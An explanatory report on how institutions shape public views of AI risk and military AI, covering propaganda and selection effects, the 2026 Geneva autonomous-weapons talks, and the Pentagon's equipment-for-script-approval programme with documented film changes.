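# How governments and AI companies shape public views of AI risk and military AI

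## What counts as institutional influence on views of AI

Governments, armed forces, AI companies, defence contractors, campaign groups and the philanthropists who fund campaigns all try to shape what people believe about how dangerous AI is, who should control it, and whether armies should use it to find and attack targets. They do much of this under their own names. Some of it reaches the public through films, news stories, university studies or think-tank reports that look independent and may or may not be. The best-documented precedent is the US military's practice of lending equipment to film-makers in return for the right to approve the script.

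Institutional influence means that an organisation with a stake in an issue changes what others publish about it, through money, access, ownership, rules or threats. A chip company that sponsors a podcast has influenced it only if the episodes differ from the ones the host would otherwise have made. A defence ministry can influence coverage without paying anyone, by choosing which reporters may visit a base.

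### Advocacy, advertising, propaganda and expertise

In open advocacy, an organisation argues its own case and readers can tell whose view it is. For example, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, published a briefing in August 2026 that urged governments to back treaty negotiations at a conference in Geneva that November.

Advertising is a message that an organisation pays to place and labels as its own, such as an AI company's television advert showing its chatbot helping a child with homework. If the broadcaster then drops a news story critical of the company to keep the company as an advertiser, that is institutional influence through advertising spending.

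Propaganda influences beliefs by controlling which evidence people see, and it can do this without making false statements. For example, a ministry would be producing propaganda if it released real footage of every AI-guided strike that hit its target and none of the strikes that missed. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) presents a mathematical model of how effective this can be, based on the tobacco industry's campaign against the evidence that smoking causes cancer.

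In the model, simulated scientists choose between two actions. Action A succeeds half the time, and everyone knows it. Action B succeeds slightly more often, but the scientists don't know whether it is slightly better or slightly worse than A. Those who favour B keep testing it, share their results and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Simulated policymakers run no tests and start out sceptical of B. They hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on only the genuine results in which B happened to do badly.

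Small studies often produce misleading results. If B really succeeds 60% of the time and each study has ten trials, about 17% of studies will show fewer than five successes, so twenty scientists testing B will produce about three misleading results per round that the propagandist can use. With a hundred trials per study, the share falls below 2%, and the propagandist gets one such result about every three rounds. Under many of the settings Weatherall and colleagues tried, the scientists converged on the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the falsehood. Policymakers who listened to more scientists were harder to fool.

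A simulation can show that the mechanism works in principle, but not that anyone has used it on AI. It does show why propaganda needs separate treatment. The propagandist in the model doesn't alter anyone's research, so an investigator looking for doctored studies would find none.

Honest expertise is the hardest of the four to tell apart from influence. An engineer at an AI company who explains to a parliamentary committee how her employer tests its models may be the best-informed person in the room, and being paid by the company does not make her wrong. But the committee often cannot check what she says. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that policymakers who know they are ignorant turn to those who have the knowledge, and that the dominant technology companies that supply it "are not disinterested". The article treats this as a route to regulatory capture, which it defines, following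 the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, as any process by which special interests affect what the state does. Capture is therefore broader than influence on views of AI, since a company that wins a tax break by lobbying has affected the state without changing what anyone else published.

### What an accusation has to show

Anyone who says that an institution changed opinion about AI is making five claims at once, and each needs its own evidence.

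1. The institution has a stake in what people believe, and the author takes its money or depends on something it controls.
2. Somebody at the institution had access to the author before publication, through a meeting, say, or a draft sent for comment.
3. The institution had power over the content. In the strongest form this is editorial control, the power to require, forbid or remove material, as distinct from merely paying for it.
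4. The content changed: what appeared differs from what would have appeared anyway.
5. An audience came to believe something that it would not otherwise have believed.

Most public accusations of influence establish that someone has a stake without showing that it changed their conclusions. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), which argues that demands for more evidence are often a pretext for delaying regulation, repeats a finding by Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) that a large majority of academic computer scientists have at some point worked for big technology companies or received funding or awards from them. These ties are a real dependence and a good reason to look further. But they are so common, presumably on every side of every dispute about AI, that they cannot show whose conclusions the money changed.

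Evidence of access and power tends to come from contracts, leaks and former employees. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) reports that technology companies generally bind their scientists with non-disclosure agreements and require approval before they publish. It also reports that Google fired the AI researcher Timnit Gebru after she refused to retract work on the problems of large language models, though Google said she had resigned. By this account, Google had a stake, access and power, but its attempt to change the content failed because Gebru refused.

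Proof that content changed is rarer, since it requires comparing the content before and after. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress internal documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on risks to children who use its virtual-reality products. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report the employees' claim that Meta deleted and edited evidence of harm. Meta says any such deletions would have been made to protect minors' privacy. The two sides disagree about the motive, but their dispute concerns identifiable changes.

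Where no earlier draft survives, an investigator needs a comparison group, such as similar films, reports or models without the suspected influence. This group is hard to choose because coverage of AI also varies for reasons unrelated to sponsors. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to classify the harms in 12,385 news articles from six countries. Social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles and 25.1% of the Israeli ones. Within the United States, right-leaning outlets mentioned those harms less often than left-leaning outlets (25.7% of articles against 36.7%) and malicious uses of AI more often (43.1% against 36.2%). So if a newspaper whose owner invests in AI writes little about job losses, the reason may be its country or its politics, and a critic has to account for both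 before blaming the owner.

Critics often assume that institutional influence changes beliefs, but a ministry may get a scene cut from a film without changing the audience's opinions. People can also be misled when no interested party is involved. In another version of their model, Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who tried to be fair by reporting one result for each side in every round. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, but under many of the model's settings they did so much more slowly than when the journalist reported every result.

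### Selection effects and self-censorship

Suppose that an AI company wants more reassuring documentaries about AI. Twenty directors are each planning a film, and five of them already think that fears about AI are overblown. The company funds three of those five and asks for nothing in return. All three of their films turn out to be reassuring, as do two of the other seventeen. No director changed a film because of the funding, but a critic who compares 100% with 12% will conclude that the funding made the films reassuring.

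This is a selection effect, in which funder and recipient agree because the funder chose someone who already held the view, not because the money changed it. It is the main innocent explanation for the pattern that critics of funding usually point to, though the outcome can be harmful even when the directors have done nothing wrong. In *Experimentation by industrial selection* (2017), Holman and Bruner argued from medical history and a formal model that industry funding can bias a whole research community without corrupting any individual in it. In their best-known case, which concerns drugs meant to prevent heart failure, industry paid for studies that measured whether the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats. Those studies found that the drugs worked very well, while other researchers, who counted deaths, found that the drugs were killing patients.

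A funder can influence public views by selecting research that is sound. The tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose work convincingly showed that asbestos causes lung cancer, and the industry welcomed evidence of a cause other than smoking. Similarly, if the three reassuring documentaries could not have found money elsewhere, the company has changed the mix of films the public sees without changing any director's views. A fair accusation would have to address which directors the company funded and which it passed over.

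Self-censorship is the opposite problem, because the work changes without any request from the institution. A screenwriter who hopes to borrow helicopters from the army might cut a scene in which an AI targeting system mistakes a hospital for a barracks before the army has read the script. There is no memo or marked-up script, and the writer can truthfully say that nobody interfered. The boundary between self-censorship and outside interference is not always clear. The Meta employees also alleged that company lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data, including data about children using virtual reality, to avoid trouble with regulators. Such advice comes close to an instruction, but a colleague who hears about it and never proposes the study is censoring himself.

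Investigators who overlook selection will overestimate an institution's power over authors, while those who overlook self-censorship will underestimate it. A simple comparison of funded and unfunded work cannot separate the two effects, and it may miss self-censorship altogether, because unfunded writers may also be censoring themselves in the hope of getting funding later.

### Mass opinion and elite opinion

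Institutions can influence the opinion of the general public or elite opinion, meaning the views of the much smaller group of officials, legislators, officers, journalists and experts who make policy or directly inform it. The distinction matters a good deal for military AI, which covers every use of AI by armed forces, from logistics and intelligence to choosing and attacking targets.

Most people encounter military AI only indirectly and judge it by mental shortcuts and existing attitudes, as *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out. Their survey of nine countries found that people were most uneasy about fully autonomous killing. Even such loosely formed public opinion sets limits. It can give a government what political scientists call a permissive consensus, in which the public is content to leave the matter to those in charge, or it can give campaigners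 something to mobilise. But a rule against a weapon can also develop among diplomats, lawyers and officers with little help from the public, which the paper treats as a separate process from the spread of moral objections among individuals.

A small number of people draft treaty clauses or choose an army's targeting software, and they often work from technical material that outsiders never see. A think-tank paper with forty readers may determine the wording they use, even if a film that moves millions of viewers doesn't affect them. An opinion poll therefore can't show whether a campaign aimed at officials worked.

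### What is at stake in late 2026

Armed forces already use AI to help select targets, and the United States reportedly did so in its 2026 air strikes on Iran. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human approving each attack, so software that proposes targets for a person to approve is not one. Activists say autonomous drones have carried out strikes in a few conflict zones, though not yet on a wide scale.

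On 21 November 2026, in Geneva, governments agreed to start drawing up rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thoeni, said that the parties had "agreed to launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The parties replaced the word "negotiate" with "elaborate" after some governments objected, and they left open whether the rules will be legally binding. The agreement goes modestly further than the 2023 mandate, which appears in a conference document from UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office. Under that mandate, a group of government experts was to formulate only "a set of elements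 of an instrument", without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be.

News outlets framed the decision differently within hours. Framing means presenting the same facts so that one consideration stands out. The New Indian Express described countries as opening a path towards a pact. ABC News ran an Associated Press story, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), which reported that the effort to set firm rules "ran aground". Both accounts are accurate, and either framing could have arisen without anyone paying for it. Both headlines also included "killer robots", a phrase that campaigners use in their own name and that draws attention to the most alarming of the many military uses of AI.

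About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations at once. Because the convention works by consensus, any one government can block a text, so influencing the opinion of a single defence ministry can matter a great deal.

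Defence contractors and AI companies can win or lose contracts depending on what governments decide, but they don't all want the same thing. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a public dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 over the limits it wanted to place on military use of its systems. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, Pope Leo XIV and the Red Cross have all called for strong rules. So have Human Rights Watch and the Future of Life Institute, which was founded by the MIT researcher Max Tegmark and warns of dangers from AI well beyond the battlefield. Groups that warn of AI risk also have a stake, because their donations, standing and access to officials depend at least partly on other people taking the danger seriously. Critics of these groups need the same evidence as critics of a contractor, starting with who paid whom and then what changed as a result.

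## How the US military exchanges equipment for script approval

The US Department of Defense publishes its rules for working with film-makers. It offers production assistance, which is military equipment, locations, personnel or advice supplied under a written agreement. In return it requires script review, in which officials read the script before filming and approve it, request changes or refuse help. The rules establish that the department has a stake in these films, access to their scripts and power to influence them, but not how often officials use that power.

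Instruction 5410.16 sets the policy for the department's own staff, and Part 238 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations contains largely the same rules. The department published its latest revision of Part 238, *DoD Assistance to Non-Government, Entertainment-Oriented Media Productions*, in the Federal Register on 9 June 2026, and it took effect on 9 July. The rules apply to feature films, television series, documentaries and computer games, but not to news reporting.

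### From first draft to final screening

The screenwriter who wants army helicopters for a film in which AI targeting software misidentifies a hospital can approach the army before she has finished the script. Army staff may answer research questions, arrange interviews with technical experts and suggest ways to develop a script that "might ultimately qualify" for help. They cannot promise anything or give an official opinion until the Pentagon's public affairs office agrees. If she drops the hospital scene at this stage, the department will never formally review a script that includes it.

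The formal request consists of a completed script and a new form, DD Form 3205, which lists the military support the producer wants. Documentary makers may send a treatment or a narrative description instead of a script. The form also covers the project's funding, insurance, timing and planned distribution, according to the proposed version of the rule, the Department of Defense's *DoD Assistance to Non-Government, Entertainment-Oriented Media Productions* (2024).

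The public affairs office then coordinates a review by every service that the script depicts. If the film has a Marine pilot and an army general, both services review it. Reviewers may suggest "changes that might resolve problems that would prevent DoD assistance", and much of the department's influence comes from this step. Officials can explain that the department won't provide the helicopters if the hospital scene stays in, and let the producer decide whether to cut it.

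The Assistant to the Secretary of Defense for Public Affairs makes the final decision. Assistance has to benefit the department or serve the national interest. Officials judge this by whether the production depicts the military in a reasonably realistic way, is likely to add to public understanding of it, or may help with recruiting and retention. Meeting one of these criteria can be enough, so a superhero film could qualify as a recruiting aid without being realistic. Favourable portrayal is not among the criteria, but *Fighting Chinese Censorship of U.S. Films by Denying Filmmakers U.S. Government Assistance* (Timmer, 2021) reports that in practice the department typically helps only films that show the military in a favourable light.

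If the Defense Department rejects a request for support, it sends the producer a letter giving the reasons. If it approves the request, the letter names a project officer and specifies which parts of the production the department will support. The department doesn't provide any equipment until both sides have signed a production assistance agreement.

From then on, the project officer or a stand-in is present every day that the production films or portrays the US military. The officer advises on uniforms, medals and haircuts and checks that the filming follows the agreed script. The officer can allow minor departures that keep to the approved story line, but larger ones go back to the public affairs office. The producer pays for the officer's flights, hotel and full-size car, and for a trailer with a desk, internet access and a toilet.

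The producer shows a rough cut to the project officer and the department's Director of Entertainment Media, early enough to make changes. The department then sees the completed film before the public does, in Washington or at another place it has agreed to.

### What the producer signs

The 2026 rule includes a sample agreement that requires the producer to get the department's consent before making any later change to the military depictions, in picture or sound. A director who has dropped the hospital scene from the approved script therefore can't put it back on the day of the shoot without that consent. The producer must also give the project officer earphones "to monitor military-themed dialogue", so an official may well hear an actor improvise a bitter line about the targeting software.

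After the rough-cut screening, the producer must remove material if the department determines that any of the following is true:

- The military sequences do not conform to the agreed script, treatment or narrative description.
- The material would disclose sensitive, security-related or classified information.
- The material violates the privacy of Defense Department personnel.

The listed conditions do not include embarrassment to the military. A scene that makes the army look careless can stay if it was in the approved script. If it wasn't, officials who dislike it can demand its removal as a departure from the script, even if it is accurate. The department decides for itself whether a condition is met, and the agreement does not define "sensitive". This amounts to editorial control, but only over the military parts of the production.

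When a producer breaks the agreement, the project officer sends a written notice, and the producer has 72 hours to fix the breach. The department may suspend its help during that time and withdraw it permanently afterwards. It may also refuse the company's future requests and revoke its general release, which is the permission to use footage and sound recordings of service members, equipment and bases. By the rough cut, a producer probably no longer needs the helicopters, but losing the right to use the footage could ruin the film. The producer can appeal only to the Director of Entertainment Media, who is also one of the officials entitled to review the rough cut.

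Companies can apparently negotiate some of the wording. Paramount's 2020 *Production Assistance Agreement* with the Department of Defense, for the seventh *Mission: Impossible* film, required consent only for "material" changes to military depictions. Its clauses on earphones, removal and the 72-hour period are almost identical to those in the 2026 sample. The department's separate sample agreement for documentaries has the same consent and removal clauses but leaves out the earphones and the Washington screening.

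### Where the subsidy lies

The department says its assistance should cost taxpayers nothing extra, because producers repay any expense the military would not otherwise have had. The Department of Defense's instruction *DoD Assistance to Non-Government, Entertainment-Oriented Media Productions* (2015) sets out the billing rules, which the 2026 revision barely changed. Producers pay for fuel, maintenance, supplies, travel and civilian overtime, and for flying hours unless the flight coincides with a legitimate training or operational mission. The department ordinarily charges no rent for buildings or equipment. It also doesn't charge for the working time of active-duty personnel assigned to the production when it sees a significant benefit to itself.

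In an example with invented figures, a producer needs a helicopter for ten flying hours and a hangar to use as a set. Six of the hours fall within a training flight the unit had already planned. The producer reimburses the military $20,000 for the other four hours, at $5,000 an hour, and $3,000 for the project officer's travel and hotel. The training hours, the crew's pay and the hangar are free. If the cheapest substitute, perhaps a foreign helicopter, a purpose-built set and some digital effects, would have cost $115,000, the producer saves $92,000.

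In this example the army has spent little or nothing that it would not have spent anyway, so the department can truthfully say that the film cost taxpayers nothing extra. Critics can also truthfully call the $92,000 a subsidy, and the producer stands to lose roughly that amount by refusing a script change.

The real savings are hard to estimate. The 2015 instruction allows the department to lend its assets only when similar civilian ones are not reasonably available, to avoid competing with private business. This rule protects companies that rent out aircraft, but it also means the military mostly lends things for which producers have no close substitute, which gives it more influence over the script.

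*The Militarization of Movies and Television* (Mirrlees, 2025) conveys the scale of the subsidy by comparing the price of an F-35 fighter, more than $80 million, with the average budget of a television episode, $2 million to $5 million. This comparison overstates the subsidy, because a studio that couldn't borrow an F-35 would rewrite the scene or use digital effects, not buy one. Mirrlees acknowledges that nobody has independently estimated the total.

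The department's claim also depends on counting costs one production at a time. Each service runs an entertainment liaison office, and no single film adds to its salaries, but the department would not need these offices without the programme. Mirrlees found no separate budget line for them. In the Federal Register, the department puts the cost of reviewing a request at about $37, based on 45 minutes of one official's time. Forty-five minutes is hardly enough to read a feature script, let alone for several services to review it.

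### How many productions

The department receives about 200 requests a year and supports about 100 projects, of which seven on average are feature films. Most of the rest are documentaries, unscripted shows and other entertainment. Some producers presumably lose their funding or change their plans, so officials may refuse fewer than half of all requests.

Critics usually cite a larger number, more than 2,500 productions. Davis Winkie reported in Army Times that the department has supported that many since the military set up a Hollywood liaison office in the late 1940s. Mirrlees gives the same total but counts from the beginnings of Hollywood, more than a century ago. The two totals appear to be the same claim, since Mirrlees cites *Theaters of War*, a 2022 documentary by the communication scholar Roger Stahl, and Winkie was writing about that documentary.

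The claim of 2,500 productions is compatible with the official figures, since it works out to about 33 a year from the late 1940s to 2022, well below the current rate of 100. Feature films must be a minority of the 2,500, however. Seven a year over the same period comes to about 525, and Timmer cites an estimate of more than 800 films since 1917, or just under eight a year.

Both sets of figures count only assisted productions, so they leave out other effects of the programme, such as self-censorship and films that producers abandoned when the department refused to help.

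### The rules in 1964 and 2015

The US military has exchanged equipment for script approval since at least 1964. That year, the Department of Defense's *Procedures for DoD Assistance on Production of Non-Government Motion Pictures* required producers to state "the identifiable benefits for the DoD" and submit four copies of the script. The department committed to assisting only after it approved the script and the equipment list. If it assigned a project officer, that officer made sure filming followed the approved script and could suspend assistance if it didn't. The completed production went to Washington for review before release, preferably while picture and sound were still on separate reels.

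The 1964 instruction also gave the first applicant some protection from competitors. If a second producer proposed a film on the same specific subject, the department would not consider helping while the first was making satisfactory progress. Officials could therefore affect which of two rival films got made without changing either script.

The 1964 text neither requires producers to remove material after the review nor sets a 72-hour period. The 2015 version, which replaced one from 1988, does both. That revision followed a controversy about the department's help with *Zero Dark Thirty*, a film about the hunt for Osama bin Laden, and the casting of serving Navy SEALs in *Act of Valor*. The Washington Times (2014) reported that, in response, the Pentagon was considering requiring active-duty personnel to get written permission before taking part in any film. The 2015 instruction barred on-duty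 personnel from speaking scripted dialogue without written approval and required department-level approval for documentaries.

The penalties have become harsher. Under the 2015 sample agreement, a producer who broke the terms risked losing military resources for the current project. Paramount's 2020 agreement added two penalties, loss of the general release and loss of future support, and the 2026 rule put both into the published sample.

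### The ban on helping films that yield to Chinese censors

The department revised the rule in 2026 mainly to implement section 1257 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2023. The section bars assistance to any project that has complied, or is likely to comply, with a demand from the Chinese government, the Chinese Communist Party, or an entity under their direction to censor its content "in a material manner to advance the national interest" of China.

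Studios have a strong motive to comply with such demands. Chinese cinemas took $9.3 billion in 2019, compared with $11.4 billion in the United States and Canada. Timmer reports that China admitted only 34 foreign films a year on revenue-sharing terms, and all of them needed the censors' approval. In 2020 Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SCRIPT Act, which would have denied federal help to studios that altered films for China. Congress never enacted it, but Cruz put similar provisions into the 2023 defence bill, according to Fox News' *Sen. Ted Cruz*. The department added the ban to its internal instruction in June 2023, as Task & Purpose reported at the time.

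A producer must now certify that the project has not given in to a Chinese demand for cuts and is not likely to. A producer who receives such a demand later must notify the project officer immediately in writing. The officer judges the risk from the producer's statements and any verifiable information from other sources. The Department of Defense pointed out in 2024 that a film can still play in Chinese cinemas, but the film loses its eligibility for military support if its producer makes a material cut on Chinese orders. The department expects the ban to reduce requests for support by only about five a year.

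The ban concerns compliance with a demand, but Timmer describes film-makers who alter their work before the censors have asked for anything. The SCRIPT Act would have covered them, whereas under section 1257 a studio that removes a Taiwanese flag on its own initiative appears to remain eligible for military help.

The proposed rule drew five public comments, all generally supportive. But one commenter worried that officials would have too much discretion to decide whether a producer was "likely" to comply, and might use it to deter any film that showed China favourably, which could contribute to anti-Chinese racism. The commenter suggested that producers instead simply promise not to comply and refund the assistance if they broke that promise. The department replied in the Federal Register that no substantive change was necessary because a project must meet several requirements, including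 the certification and the usual tests of benefit to the military or the nation. This hardly answers the complaint, because extra requirements give officials more grounds for refusal and none of them specifies how much evidence would make compliance "likely".

Jacobin's *The Pentagon Has Decided to Battle Chinese Film Censorship* (2024) objected that the new policy ignores the department's own influence over films. The comparison with Chinese censorship is fair up to a point, since both governments offer studios something valuable and ask for changes in return. But Chinese censors can block a film's release in their country, a power the Pentagon doesn't have in the United States.

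### The First Amendment and on-screen disclosure

The legal case for the programme depends on filmmakers' freedom to go without its help. The First Amendment generally forbids the US government to restrict speech because of its message. Critics argue that the department violates this principle when it lends equipment to films that praise the military and refuses it to films that don't. Filmmakers have no right to borrow military equipment, but under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government may not deny people even a discretionary benefit to penalise their speech.

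*Rust v. Sullivan*, a 1991 Supreme Court decision, supports the government's side. Congress had funded family-planning services on condition that the funded projects did not advocate abortion, counsel patients about it or refer them for it. The Court upheld the condition, reasoning that the government may pay for one activity without paying for the alternative, as long as recipients can still say what they like outside the funded programme. Timmer applies this reasoning to films and concludes that the assistance programme is probably constitutional, because a producer the department turns down can still make the same film without its help.

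By the same reasoning, Timmer finds that the SCRIPT Act would probably have been unconstitutional. It would have disqualified a company for changes it had made to any of its films in the previous three years, including films made without government support. The current ban looks easier to defend because it applies only to the project for which the producer wants help.

*Rust* is reassuring only to the extent that producers can manage without the military's help. Just after the Second World War and the Korean War, they had no private source for the equipment, and Winkie writes in Army Times that the department's decision often determined whether a project went ahead. He described the programme in those years as "soft censorship". Since then, productions with large enough budgets have been able to find aircraft abroad or borrow a ship from a museum, though smaller ones presumably still have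 to do without.

Timmer also assumes that the programme exists to promote a favourable image of the military, which would make it natural to refuse unfavourable films. But the published criteria are realism, public understanding and recruiting. An official who rejects an accurate but unflattering script can't easily cite realism or public understanding, and has to rely on recruiting or the department's own benefit.

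Winkie reports that a group of critics, made up of academics and film professionals, wants films and programmes to disclose Pentagon support, much as they already carry age ratings and piracy warnings. Under the sample agreement, the producer uses "best efforts" to thank the department in the end credits, in type of the usual size. Viewers who read the credit learn that the military helped, but not that it approved the script.

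A standard notice would apply to every assisted production, whatever its view of the military, and so avoid the complaint about favouring one side. Film-makers might still object to a law that required them to display a government message. The nearest precedent in Timmer's article is *Meese v. Keene* (1987), in which the Supreme Court upheld labelling rules for political propaganda distributed by foreign agents, partly because the rules did not stop anyone from distributing it. It is uncertain how far that reasoning extends to American studios. The department could avoid the problem by requiring the notice in its own agreement, since producers who disliked it could decline the help. Even then, a bare notice would not show whether officials had corrected the uniforms or removed a scene.

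## What military and intelligence reviewers have changed in films

Officials seldom publish the changes they ask film-makers to make. Most evidence of specific changes comes from internal documents that journalists and academics have obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request US government records. One batch covers about two years of work at the Pentagon's central entertainment office. *Pentagon Documents Reveal How the DOD Bullies Movie and TV Producers* (2021), by the British journalist Tom Secker, quotes the batch at length and describes it as the first release of its kind from that office.

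Secker wrote the article for RT, a Russian state broadcaster with an obvious stake in making the Pentagon look bad. His quotations are specific enough for others to check, but his conclusion that the Pentagon is carrying out a "hostile takeover of Hollywood" goes well beyond what they show.

### Scripts that changed after an objection

The clearest entry concerns *NCIS: New Orleans*, a television series about investigators who work for the US Navy. The entertainment office objected to a draft script in which a team of former Army Rangers, who are elite infantry, worked as "killers for hire". An update a few days later recorded that the film-makers were "working to remove all references" to the killers' past as Rangers, but only the broadcast episode could confirm that they did so.

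The office's change protected the Rangers' reputation, but it does not appear to have corrected a factual error. Matthew Alford, who teaches about propaganda at the University of Bath, quotes the department's criteria in the notes to a 2016 article. They required fiction to offer a "feasible interpretation of military life, operations, and policies", and a few former soldiers could feasibly kill for money.

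Other entries are vaguer. The office supported the final season of the spy drama *Homeland* after its showrunner made "significant edits to the problematic areas" of the scripts. Secker quotes no description of the problems. He notes that the season anticipated what he calls a false story about Russia funding the Taliban, but nothing he quotes connects that storyline to the edits.

Sometimes officials want more of the military on screen. Clint Eastwood's *The 15:17 to Paris* tells how three Americans, two of them servicemen, overpowered a gunman on a train. Officials approved help only after making sure the film would "create enough military portrayal to justify use of our assets".

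The CIA runs its own dealings with Hollywood, and *Zero Dark Thirty*, Kathryn Bigelow's 2012 film about the bin Laden hunt, is a well-documented example. In late 2011 the screenwriter, Mark Boal, "verbally shared" his script with the agency's public affairs staff over five phone calls, according to The Independent's *CIA prevented scenes of torture appearing in Zero Dark Thirty*. The calls were meant to help promote "an appropriate portrayal" of the agency and the operation, according to a CIA memo summarising them that the website Gawker later obtained.

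Gulf News' *CIA requested Zero Dark Thirty rewrites, memo reveals* lists three changes. In the draft script, the heroine, a CIA officer called Maya, helped waterboard a prisoner, but in the film she only observes. The screenwriter, Mark Boal, also cut an interrogation that used a dog, and a rooftop party in Islamabad where CIA staff drank and one fired a gun into the air.

The Week's *Did the CIA shadow-edit Zero Dark Thirty?* reports that Boal, the film's writer, replied that the film-makers had honoured requests to keep operational details and identities confidential but had made the final decisions themselves. Confidentiality doesn't explain why he cut a drunken party, though he may be right about who decided. Gulf News wrote that the CIA had made requests, while IBTimes UK's *CIA 'Pressured' Zero Dark Thirty Writer to Drop Torture Scenes* wrote that it "demanded" the cuts. But Boal wanted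 access to the agency's people, which gave its requests weight even if no one made a threat.

The cuts made CIA officers look better but did not give the agency control of the story. Jack Cloonan, who had worked in the FBI's bin Laden unit, wrote in *It's time for the truth on enhanced interrogation* (2013) that the film presents torture as effective and necessary, and attributed this to its makers' own artistic and political choices. The CIA's acting director, Michael Morell, complained to staff that the film took "significant artistic license" while presenting itself as historically accurate. Opinio Juris' *CIA Comments on Zero Dark Thirty* (2012) reproduces his message.

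### Refusals and productions that went ahead alone

The Pentagon refused to help Rob Reiner make *Shock and Awe*, a film about the case for invading Iraq. Secker quotes its objection to the film's premise that the White House and the Defense Department had tied Saddam Hussein to the September 11 attacks and "fabricated evidence" about nuclear weapons. Officials may have sincerely thought this inaccurate, but they were judging an accusation against their own department. Reiner released the film anyway.

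The department also refused a documentary about Operation Eagle Claw, the failed American attempt in 1980 to rescue hostages from Iran. That request went up to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, which suggests that the concern went beyond details such as uniforms. Secker reports that this film and a rejected documentary about the Guantanamo trials appear never to have been released, and he blames the Pentagon for the loss of the first. He may be right, but film projects often collapse whether or not the military refuses them. A feature about the Bermuda Triangle also seems never to have been released, and officials had simply thought its script was poor.

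Christopher Nolan asked for Osprey and Chinook aircraft for *Tenet*. The National Guard and the Air Force expressed interest "if military characterizations are rewritten emphasizing military mission". Nolan stopped responding to their calls. An official guessed that he and his producer "were reluctant to make changes needed to gain DOD support". They finished the film without military support.

*The Code*, a 2019 CBS drama about Marine Corps lawyers, is harder to reconcile with the idea that producers deal with the military only by choice. Its showrunner turned down several offers of help from the Marines' entertainment office. In the early episodes, a congressman and former marine was accused of executing an Iraqi civilian. A dead marine's widow also sued the Corps, challenging the Feres doctrine, which largely prevents service members and their families from suing the government over injuries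 and deaths in service.

Marine leaders somehow got hold of these episodes before CBS broadcast them and complained of "serious shortcomings in the depiction of the Marines". According to the Pentagon's report, CBS wanted "to correct the problems in future episodes by accepting DoD assistance". Later in the series, the widow abandoned her lawsuit and began a romance with a key witness. CBS cancelled the show within months.

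Secker concludes that the department "sabotaged" *The Code* because it disliked the show's politics. The documents partly support this, since they show that Marine leaders complained about a production that had declined their help and that the network made concessions the showrunner had not. But no quoted document shows an official asking the writers to end the lawsuit, and networks cancel new dramas for many reasons, mainly low ratings.

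### What the records contain on drones and AI

None of the script changes that Secker quotes concerns an autonomous weapon, a targeting system or a military computer. Robots appear in two of the films he lists as having military help. In *Finch*, an engineer builds a robot to look after his dog, and in *Transformers: The Last Knight*, the robots are aliens. Secker mentions no requested change to either film.

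In the 2024 thriller *Land of Bad*, Russell Crowe plays a drone pilot. Its director, William Eubank, told the Hollywood Reporter that Jason Kinney, an instructor who trained troops to direct air strikes at the army's Fort Irwin, had invited the film-makers to see the work. They stayed for two weeks, practised calling in strikes from F-35 fighters and met drone operators. "We just scrapped how we had written the initial film", Eubank said.

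In *Department of Defense support for 2024 movie "Land of Bad"* (2024), Brett Carollo of the nonprofit Decoding Culture Foundation asked the Pentagon for every document about its involvement with the film. The department replied that it had "no responsive documents". Carollo appealed, citing Eubank's interview, and the published correspondence ends without an answer.

The department and Eubank could both be telling the truth, since an invitation from one instructor might not create any paperwork at the Pentagon. In that case, contact with the military led the film-makers to rewrite an entire drone film, and the office that reviews scripts kept no record of it. Eubank doesn't describe anyone asking for a change, and he may just have learned how drone crews work and written a more accurate film. Without the abandoned draft, an outsider can't tell whether the rewrite made drones look better,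 worse or just more realistic.

The lack of documents on AI may mean that reviewers had no objections, that few producers asked for help with films about it, or that the conversations left no written record. The Pentagon's dislike of plots about Rangers who commit murder is not evidence of how it would treat a film in which targeting software selects a hospital as a target.

### A House of Dynamite

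Kathryn Bigelow worked with the CIA on *Zero Dark Thirty*, but she kept the government out of her 2025 Netflix thriller, *A House of Dynamite*, which had no official reviewer. "I felt that we needed to be more independent", she told CBS, according to TheWrap's *Pentagon Insists ‘A House of Dynamite’ Nuclear Attack Is ‘Vastly Different’*. She did hire technical advisers who had worked at the Pentagon, and they were with her on every day of filming.

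In the film, a single nuclear missile of unknown origin is heading for Chicago. Soldiers at Fort Greely, Alaska, try to stop it with two ground-based interceptors, rockets that release a device meant to collide with the warhead in space. One interceptor malfunctions and the other misses. An adviser to the president puts the chance of a hit at 61% and compares the task to hitting a bullet with a bullet. The defence secretary is appalled that $50 billion has bought odds close to a coin toss.

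On 16 October 2025, the Missile Defense Agency, which runs the interceptors, circulated an internal memo about the film just before its streaming release. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Frets Over ‘A House of Dynamite’ Doomsday Scenario* (2025) made the memo public nine days later. The agency accepted that the interceptor's miss in the film was for dramatic effect, but wrote that its real interceptors "have displayed a 100% accuracy rate in testing for more than a decade".

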